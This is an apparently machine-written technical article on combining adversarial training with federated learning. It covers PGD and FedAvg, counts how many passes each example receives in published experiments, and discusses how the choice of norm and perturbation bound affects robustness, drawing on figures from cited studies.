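# Adversarial training in federated learning: few passes per example, unlike client data and the choice of perturbation bound

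## What adversarial training and federated learning each need

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resist inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. The model trains on such inputs, generated against its current weights. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the copies. Researchers developed adversarial training on pooled datasets that they could inspect and reuse as often as they liked. In federated learning, the data are not pooled, nobody can inspect them, and reuse may be limited.

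### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can cause an error, but the problem isn't limited to images. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a spammer who adjusts a message until it gets past a filter.

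The stated limit on the size of a change is the perturbation bound, written ε. It has to be given with a norm, which defines how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the changed input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. All the inputs within ε of the original form its ε-ball, which is box-shaped under the ℓ∞ norm.

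A common bound for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by up to 8 levels. Bounds in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while the ℓ2 track of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a bound of 0.5.

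### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a number measuring how wrong the model's answers are, small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

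Here x is an input, y its correct label, D the data distribution, and δ the change to x. The inner maximisation finds the change within the bound that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its update is

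$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The search starts from a random point inside the ε-ball S around x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and uses only the sign of each entry to move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to that limit. After a set number of repetitions, the training step uses the final image, with its original correct label, in place of the clean one.

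The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does all this in one step of size ε. It takes much less computation than PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large bounds, networks trained on it overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes. This evidence is empirical and does not prove that a model is safe. It also covers only the chosen kind of change, so a model trained against small ℓ∞ changes may still fail against other distortions.

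Robust training also requires a larger network than ordinary training. In the same experiments, small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks learned successfully with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly (its clean accuracy) after robust training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the robustly trained network classified 45.8% correctly (its robust accuracy).

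Centralised results have improved a good deal since, but robust training still takes much more computation than ordinary training and tends to lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy at the same bound under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that tests more strictly than PGD alone. It estimates that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and its scaling experiments included runs equivalent to 100 to 2,000 epochs (complete passes) over CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Bunzel could match 96 models in the same RobustBench track to ordinary models of the same or a related architecture, and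 found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is useful for training but private, so the data stay on the phones, called clients, which send only model updates to a server. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model, each client trains it on local data, and the server combines their updates.

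Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, combines the returned models by a weighted mean of their weights:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Client k holds $n_k$ of the n examples and returns the model $w^k_{t+1}$. The server weights each model by $n_k/n$ when it averages them, so a client with 600 photographs counts twice as much as one with 300. A local epoch is one pass by a client over its own data within a round. The number of local epochs, E, matters because sending models is slow and more local work per round usually means fewer rounds.

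Every FedAvg round begins from a shared model because averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks works better when they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of models trained on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

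The local models start out identical but stay similar only for a while. If clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed), each client has something like a random sample of the whole, and local training moves all the models in roughly the same direction. With non-IID data, the distributions differ between clients, and each model moves towards what fits its own client's data. This movement of local models away from each other and from the global model is called client drift. It is still a problem in ordinary training, and *Roughness-Informed Federated Learning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the damage it does to convergence.

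Client data can differ in several ways, two of which are common in experiments. Under label skew, some classes are more common on one client than on another. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. Under feature skew, examples of the same class look different. Parked cars, for instance, look different where it snows. Most experiments create label skew by dividing an existing dataset according to its labels, which is convenient but probably produces tidier differences than those between real users.

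The same survey separates two settings that place very different demands on a training method.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones or sensors, up to about 10 billion | Usually 2 to 100 organisations or data centres |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, often varying with the hour | Almost always available |
| Participation | Probably once in a training task | Possible in every round |
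| Reliability | 5% or more of a round's clients may drop out | Relatively reliable |
| Usual bottleneck | Communication | Communication or computation |

A typical cross-device run selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and lasts 500 to 10,000 rounds. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta have all built production systems of this kind, and lists FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms. The server has limited control over which devices take part, because a phone trains only when it meets local conditions such as being idle and charging. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) divides federated learning into the same two settings.

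### Joining the two

Plain federated adversarial training puts the min-max objective inside each client's share of the work and leaves the server's averaging alone. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, set it out as a loop:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients.
2. Each client runs PGD on its own examples, against its own copy of the model.
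3. The client updates its copy on the resulting adversarial examples, generating new ones as the copy changes, for E local epochs.
4. The client returns its weights, and the server averages them in proportion to data size.

Adversarial examples stay on the client that generated them, and the server doesn't require any information about how local training works. Implementations of step 3 vary, and some mix clean examples into each batch. Shah and colleagues also repeated the averaging test with adversarial training. They trained two copies of a model from the same initialization on separate IID parts of CIFAR-10, then averaged them. The averaged model had a much lower loss than either copy on both clean and adversarial inputs.

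### Why a federated model needs the defence

PGD requires the model's weights. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to work from a substitute model or from the answers to queries. A federated server has to send the weights to clients to train the model. Avent and colleagues conclude that this may give any malicious client access to the model, and that federated learning therefore increases the need for defences against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the weights. If a client took part only in an earlier round, it has an older version of the model, and they class an attack using that version as a stale white-box attack.

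Kim and colleagues tested attacks between clients in a federation of 40 with non-IID data. The undefended FedAvg model classified 93% of clean CIFAR-10 test inputs correctly, but accuracy fell to zero when one client used the shared model to craft 10-step PGD attacks against another. Clients that trained alone kept 33% accuracy under attack, but reached only 38% on clean inputs. Federation therefore raises clean accuracy but also gives every client a copy of the model that it can use to attack the others.

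The attacker does not need the victim's exact weights. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that a client crafted on its own local model and then used against other models. The system used FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises local models for moving far from the global one. Without a defence, accuracy fell below 1% in every configuration tested. With federated adversarial training as a baseline defence, one network kept between 78% and 84% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. These figures look better than the best centralised results only because the attacker worked from a different model, so they are not comparable with white-box scores.

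Whether adversarial training is enough against an insider is open to dispute. Kim and colleagues found that it brought only limited improvement when the attacker held the same model as the victim. Combining it with personalised models, which differ from client to client, raised robustness to insiders by at least 60% in relative terms. This approach still uses adversarial training, but it gives up the single global model.

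### Four difficulties

Avent and colleagues posed the problem of fitting adversarial training into federated learning in a single paragraph of their survey, which they later revised. The paragraph describes four difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others or may make them worse.

Adversarial training can take many epochs to produce much robustness, while a cross-device system may see each example only a few times. The standard recipe depends on repetition. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each example would get a new random start the next time it was used. On a phone that joins one round and makes one local pass, each example gets only one start. Still, repetition may not be essential. With rare exceptions, the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues used each image once, drawing on between 5 and 100 million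 synthetic images. A large population of phones might together hold that many examples, but no single phone does, and the server can reach only some of the phones in any round.

Adversarial training was also developed on IID data, and Avent and colleagues considered its behaviour on non-IID data unclear. Non-IID data may cause problems beyond ordinary client drift, because the attacks depend on each client's data and model, so clients with different data train against different adversaries.

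Adversarial training also requires choosing the perturbation bound, ε. Researchers working on public benchmarks can look at the images and judge how large a change leaves them recognisable. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual bound is 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but only 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. Avent and colleagues describe the choice as challenging even for IID data. In a federated system, the engineer cannot inspect the training data beforehand, and so cannot directly tell which of these cases the clients' data resemble.

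Finally, generating adversarial examples takes a lot of computation, which the clients must do. FedAvg relies on the observation that computation on a modern phone is a negligible burden compared with communication, which makes extra local work worthwhile. That argument is considerably weaker when each training step takes nine times as much computation. Methods that reuse adversarial examples need less, but Avent and colleagues expected even these to require significant computing resources, and warned of strain on memory and power in cross-device settings.

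### First results under easy conditions

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, ran what they believed to be the first study of the combination. They divided each of three datasets equally among 51 clients, had every client take part in every round, and made half of each training batch adversarial. They then compared the federated model with one trained centrally, using an ℓ∞ PGD attack for the robust figures. (Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.)

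| Dataset | ε | PGD steps | Robust accuracy, centralised | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, centralised | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Adversarial training works in federated learning in that most of the robustness survives. On CIFAR-10, the federated model lost about 3 points of robust accuracy and 5 of clean accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues call the drops modest, which seems generous for Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy fell by 11 points. Clean accuracy there fell by less than one point, so measuring it alone would not have shown the loss. The centralised CIFAR-10 baseline was also low, at 38.58% robust accuracy, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues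 had reported three years earlier against a longer attack.

The conditions made training easy. Clients sent their updates after a single batch of 64 images, so their models had almost no time to drift before the next averaging, and the procedure came close to ordinary training with very large batches. Shah and colleagues allowed a full local epoch between averages and still found almost no loss in robust accuracy with five clients and IID data. Centralized and federated training both reached 42% for one CIFAR-10 network and 44% for another. Neither experiment tested low participation, differences between clients' data or the choice of ε. When Zizzo and colleagues moved to 3,500 simulated users, with only three training in each round, the same half-adversarial method failed to converge.

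## Counting how often each example is seen

With 3,500 users and three of them training in each round, a user waits nearly 1,200 rounds on average between turns. How much its data can contribute depends on the length of the run and the work done in each turn. An engineer can estimate this before training starts:

$$\text{expected passes per example} = R \times \frac{m}{K} \times E$$

A pass is one use of an example in training. If training runs for R rounds, and in each round the server picks m of the K clients at random to train for E local epochs, each client trains in about Rm/K rounds and each of its examples gets about REm/K passes. Some methods perturb only part of each batch, and for these the expected number of adversarial passes is REm/K times the perturbed share.

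Zizzo and colleagues ran their 3,500-user experiment on FE-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters in which each writer is one client. They trained for 2,500 rounds with one local epoch per round, which gives 2,500 × 3/3,500 × 1, or about 2.1 passes per image. To make training converge, they perturbed 10% of the examples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the other 2,300. The first phase adds about 0.02 adversarial passes and the second about 1.58, for a total of about 1.6 adversarial passes per image.

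These are averages, and at such low counts the variation around them matters. Under random selection, about 12% of the writers (some 410 people) would never train. If each turn perturbs a fresh random 80% of the images, about a fifth of all images would never appear in adversarial form. The calculation also assumes that the run drew its clients from all 3,500 users. With a smaller pool, the average would rise in inverse proportion to the pool's size, to about 21 passes with 350 writers.

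Where clients train for a fixed number of steps, E is the number of steps times the batch size, divided by the number of examples on the client. If 100 clients hold 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and ten of them train per round for 30 steps with batches of 64, each client's turn covers 1,920 images, or 3.84 local epochs. Over 500 rounds, that gives 192 passes per image. Images held by several clients are seen more often. The algorithm in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) creates a common pool of images and adds a fraction α of it to every client's own data. An image in that pool gets, on average, αK times the passes that the formula gives, or five times as many with ten clients and α at 0.5.

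### Most published experiments use many passes

Shah and colleagues trained all five of their clients in every round, so with one local epoch per round, the number of passes over each example equals the number of rounds. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, one of their networks needed about 800 rounds to converge with adversarial training and fewer than 300 with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore took more than twice as many passes, and each pass also required more computation.

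Later work used a similar setup. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, used five clients, full participation and 150 rounds of one local epoch. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, ran 100 rounds, with ten local epochs on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They also tested SVHN with 20 clients and partial participation. The second row below gives the count for that test, assuming that the rounds and local epochs stayed at their defaults.

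| Set-up | Clients | Training per round | Rounds | Local epochs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, FE-MNIST | 3,500 | 3 | 2,500 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, SVHN, lowest participation | 20 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Zhu and colleagues, SVHN | 5 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
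| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10, longest local training | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Only the FE-MNIST run comes anywhere near the low exposure that Avent and colleagues had in mind for cross-device systems. The next lowest count is about 19 times higher. In the 2025 algorithm with the common pool, the server still sends the model to every client in every round.

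This choice is reasonable for some purposes. Chen and colleagues argue that federated adversarial training matters more in the cross-silo setting, where clients have the computing power for it. Five hospitals that join every round can make 150 passes over their data. But it is a mistake to expect a method that worked under these conditions to work as well on phones.

In papers that reduce communication, fewer rounds don't necessarily mean fewer passes. Shah and colleagues proposed FedDynAT, which starts with many local epochs and reduces the number during training. On the network that had needed 800 rounds, it reached similar accuracy in 100. One schedule they used starts at 50 local epochs and halves the number every five rounds. Rounding up to whole epochs, that adds up to 575 passes over 100 rounds. With this schedule, an eightfold reduction in communication would cut the number of passes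 by little more than a quarter.

### How many passes a phone can give

The typical sizes that Avent and colleagues give for cross-device training imply between 25,000 and 50 million device turns in a whole run. With ten million phones and one local epoch per turn, each example is seen between 0.0025 and 5 times on average. At the lower end, nearly all the phones contribute nothing.

*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes how Google trained a Spanish next-word model for its keyboard. Training ran for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round. A device could take part at most once every 24 hours, so each could take part at most about six times. Google set this limit because the privacy guarantee, which bounds how much any one user's data can influence the model, weakens as a device takes part more often. More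 passes in such a system therefore reduce privacy and use more time and battery.

To reach P passes, a run needs R = P × K / (m × E) rounds. With a million phones (K), 1,000 of them training per round (m) and one local epoch (E), it would need 800,000 rounds to match the 800 passes in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. At the Spanish keyboard model's training pace, that would take about six and a half years.

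Researchers can simulate the strict version of this setting. *SparseFed* (2021), a study of defences against clients that send malicious updates, trained on FE-MNIST with each device taking part exactly once and each data point seen once. It aimed for at least 50 devices per round. None of the adversarial set-ups in the table works this way, and *SparseFed* did no adversarial training, but its protocol would suit a test of it.

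### More passes can also hurt

Centralised adversarial training usually makes many passes over the data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained for 200 epochs in their standard CIFAR-10 experiments, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained for up to ten times as many in their scaling runs. Most of the cross-silo experiments in the table use similar numbers of epochs.

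Rice and colleagues also found that robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while accuracy on the adversarial training examples kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak recovered about as much robustness as most of the improved training algorithms published by then had added. So the field's customary 200 passes shouldn't be taken as the number robustness requires.

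Federated runs show a similar decline. Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between the best and last robust accuracy of plain federated adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 6 percentage points when clients trained with a perturbation bound of 2/255 and 13 points at 8/255. On SVHN, with a fifth as many passes and bounds from 1/255 to 4/255, the gap was about 5 to 6 points.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to differences between clients, which local attacks make worse. There is some evidence for this, since the decline was steeper than in centralised training and persisted when they cut local training to one epoch per round. Repetition may still account for part of it, as they also suggested that local models might be overfitting in different directions when clients had IID data. A run of two or six passes is probably too short for this problem to appear. Methods that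 improve results by preventing a late collapse may therefore help less on phones than their published results suggest.

### Repeats, gradient steps and distinct examples

"Limited exposure" can mean that each example is seen only a few times, that the model gets only a few gradient steps (updates of the weights) regardless of how many examples go into each step, or that training includes only a few distinct examples. The pass count measures only the first of these.

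The model takes roughly R × E × n/B sequential steps, where n is the number of examples on a client and B is the batch size. Clients in the same round work in parallel, so doubling the clients per round doubles the passes and makes the averaged update less noisy, but doesn't add sequential steps.

The table below compares two published runs with a hypothetical run that visits every FE-MNIST writer once, 50 at a time. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) reports that FE-MNIST has 3,500 writers with hundreds of images each. The calculation assumes 200 images per writer and, as in the experiment by Zizzo and colleagues, batches of ten.

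| Run | Passes per example | Sequential steps | Distinct examples reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, five clients, CIFAR-10 | 800 | about 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Zizzo and colleagues, FE-MNIST | 2.1 | about 50,000 | about 620,000 |
| Every FE-MNIST writer once, 50 per round | 1 | about 1,400 | 700,000 |

The two FE-MNIST runs make almost the same number of passes over the data, and the second reaches slightly more of it. But the second run runs out of clients after 70 rounds and takes about one thirty-fifth as many steps as the first. If it produced a weak model, the number of passes would not be the reason.

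One published comparison comes close to isolating the effect of repeated passes. Zhu and colleagues lowered participation on SVHN from all 20 clients per round to four, which cut the expected passes over each example from 200 to 40, again assuming default settings. The number of sequential steps stayed the same, and practically every client would still have taken part over the 100 rounds. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 70.32% to 69.63%, and clean accuracy from 92.14% to 91.93%, so the extra 160 passes contributed almost nothing. However, SVHN is an easy dataset of house numbers, and 40 passes is still far more than a phone is likely to make over its data.

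Losing steps may be more serious. Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 5 clients and then among as many as 100. If all clients still joined every round for 150 rounds, each image got the same 150 passes. But with 100 clients, each client had a twentieth as much data as with 5, and so took a twentieth as many steps between averages. With plain federated adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 26.74% to 15.37% and clean accuracy from 46.96% to 23.86%.

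Chen and colleagues suggest that more clients make convergence harder, which is consistent with a shortage of steps. Smaller and more lopsided local datasets could also explain the fall. But Zhu and colleagues went from 10 clients to 50 without losing robustness (31.24% and 32.91%). At their default of ten local epochs, even the 50-client run had about 31,000 sequential steps. The two experiments divided the data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. A study that varied steps and passes separately would settle the question and would not need much compute.

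### Whether new examples can replace repeats

The case for more distinct examples has a theoretical basis. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a cloud of points with a normal distribution around its own centre. For suitable amounts of noise, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with high ordinary accuracy. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to

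$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where d is the number of input values. Repeating the same examples cannot get round this bound, because it concerns the information in the sample and applies however long one trains. It does depend on the distribution. In a second model, with binary inputs somewhat like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits, the gap disappeared once the classifier could apply a threshold to its inputs first. The result therefore gives no figure for how many photographs a real system needs.

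Experiments with very large datasets, including the single-use runs of Bartoldson and colleagues, suggest the same. But the synthetic images in those runs came from generative models trained on CIFAR-10, so their variety derives from 50,000 photographs.

Adversarial training can also work with few passes over real images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained on more than a billion images from the web. For most of the run they used small images and weak attacks that took little compute, then finished with a shorter phase of stronger attacks. Their largest model raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 11.4 percentage points for ℓ∞ changes. Because the collection is so large, several billion training samples amount to only a handful of passes over it.

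Both experiments pooled their data and replaced repeated examples with new ones, using well-mixed batches and enough steps to make use of the new examples. At 200 examples per device turn, the Spanish keyboard run's 13 million turns would match their data volume, with 2.6 billion examples. But the run spread those examples over 2,000 rounds, each of which averaged thousands of separately trained models. With 20 local steps per turn, the model would have taken 40,000 steps in sequence, and the steps within each turn would have used one person's data.

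The FE-MNIST run is the closest to a federated test. At about two passes per image it reached 33.69% robust accuracy, against 37.21% for a centralised model, which suggests that adversarial training can work with few repeats. But this is one result on small greyscale characters, and it took careful tuning of the adversarial share. For an engineer planning a phone deployment, it is useful to start by writing down the expected passes, the sequential steps and the number of clients the run will reach. If the number of steps falls furthest short of a centralised run, recruiting more phones per round won't help.

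## What a perturbation bound means and what a wrong one costs

An engineer can work out the number of passes and steps from the training schedule alone. The perturbation bound is harder to set because it depends on what the data look like and what an attacker can do to them. The engineer has to choose a norm and a value for ε, and a mistake in either can produce a model that scores well in testing but fails in use.

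### The norm decides which attacker the model resists

Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values, and ℓ0, which is the number of values changed. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on CIFAR-10 with bounds of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These bounds allow quite different attacks. The ℓ1 bound lets an attacker turn at most four black pixels white, since each pixel has three colour values. Under the ℓ∞ bound, an attacker can't turn even one black pixel white, but can change all 3,072 values by up to 8/255 each, for an ℓ1 total of about 96.

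Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained separate MNIST models against each of three norms, then attacked every model with all three. The table gives each model's robust accuracy, and the last column gives its union accuracy, which counts only the images it classifies correctly under every attack.

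| Trained against | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ1, ε = 10 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, strongest attack per image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained model fell from 71.0% to 16.4% when the attacker switched to ℓ1, which was no better than a model with no defence. Training against ℓ1 carried over better, and an ℓ1-trained model kept 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

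Weak testing can hide this. Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST model with PGD and reported good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture and measured 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at a bound of 2. An attack that ignored gradients and used only the model's answers cut accuracy to 14.0%. The network had learned filters that stay switched off until a pixel passes a threshold, so the gradient that PGD follows was zero in the directions that mattered.

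### Robustness to several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict between norms can be unavoidable. Their toy problem has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature that usually equals the class and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse the correlation of every weak feature but cannot flip the strong one. A small ℓ1 change can flip the strong feature if applied only to it. After an ℓ∞ attack on class +1 or an ℓ1 attack on class −1, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which on average is no better than guessing.

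The conflict is less extreme on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on whichever of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 examples raised the loss more, union accuracy reached 61.1%. Without any conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two specialised models' scores. An attacker can do more damage by combining kinds of change. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker blended the two.

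Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, which combines the norms into a single attack during training, and researchers still compare against it. In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), MSD has a union accuracy of 15.21% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, and the new method reaches 18.23%. Such figures mean little unless the bounds are also given. *S2O* (2026) reports results for two sets of bounds, one with ℓ∞ at 2/255 and the other at 8/255, and notes that union accuracy can never exceed accuracy under the hardest single norm.

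This is mostly unexplored in federated learning. Zhu and colleagues note that different clients may face different kinds of attack, and that nobody has established whether federated adversarial training can protect them all. The obvious approach, having every client train against every norm, takes a lot of computation, because the computation required by the training schemes that Tramèr and Boneh tested grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

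### Where 0.3 and 8/255 come from

The two customary values spread largely because Mądry and colleagues used them. The researchers wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they did not derive either number from a measurement of the data. Many later papers copy these values. *SORA* (2026), for example, uses 8/255 on most of its datasets because previous work did.

A bound of 0.3 works for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A background pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3, and a stroke pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.7, so any threshold between those values recovers the digit. Tramèr and Boneh found that ℓ∞-trained networks learn this thresholding, with filters that switch on at about 0.3 and 0.7. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) concluded that the defence of Mądry and colleagues was not much better than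 converting the image to black and white first. Thresholding doesn't work on photographs because their greys carry information. The bound also has a ceiling for any image, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can make the whole image uniformly grey.

People can probably see many changes of 8/255, though the usual defence of that bound is that they can't. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and most of the time even at 4/255. A visible change can still be worth defending against if nobody is looking, or if it leaves the right answer obvious. But then the bound has to be justified on the grounds that the change preserves the true class, and whether it does depends on the images.

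Studies often use smaller bounds for medical images. *SORA* cuts ε to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale tissue images, to avoid changing the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and reports that robust models trained at 8/255 had slightly but consistently lower test accuracy.

The perturbation bounds customary for images lose their meaning on other kinds of data. If a thermometer's range of −40 to 85 °C is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 is 3.9 °C, which may not matter in a warehouse but is more than the difference between a healthy person and one with a high fever. Radio signals need a different norm as well as a different number, and *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (2023) limits the attacker by an ℓ2 power budget. For tables of mixed data, *TabAttackBench*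 (2025) found that suitable values of ε vary significantly between models and datasets. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) says that, as far as its authors know, researchers have chosen these values arbitrarily.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, because a spammer has to replace whole characters or words. One workaround is to perturb embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its input. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) does this, finds a suitable bound ε by trial, and divides it by ten whenever the perturbed input fails to raise the loss. Such a bound depends on the scale of one model's embeddings, and it is hard to say which edits to a message it covers.

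### The cost of a bound that is too small

A model trained at a small ε may have almost no robustness to perturbations slightly larger than ε. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST models at four ℓ∞ bounds and attacked each model with PGD at two bounds.

| Training ε | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
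|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Training at two-thirds of the attacker's bound gave 6% robust accuracy. Accuracy probably falls more sharply past the training bound on MNIST than on other datasets, because a learned threshold either holds or fails. Mądry and colleagues also saw a sharp drop just past the training bound on MNIST and did not mention one for CIFAR-10.

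From this table, 0.4 looks like the best choice. It wins in both columns.

### The cost of a bound that is too large

The accuracy figures in that table rest on the assumption that the attacker's changes never alter what an image shows. PGD training depends on it too, since it gives the original label to every perturbed image it generates inside the ε-ball. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial perturbations to exclude changes that alter the true label. If ε is large enough to allow such changes, training teaches the model to ignore them. Tramèr and colleagues study this failure, and Kairouz and colleagues cite their work in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* when noting that ε is difficult to set.

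Tramèr and colleagues tried to make images that stay within the bound but show a different digit. For each of 100 random test digits, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of another class to find a close match. It then moved the test digit towards that match as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a digit other than the original.

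People changed their answer for 21% of the automatically altered images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. For the images altered by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%. None of the 100 clean images met the test.

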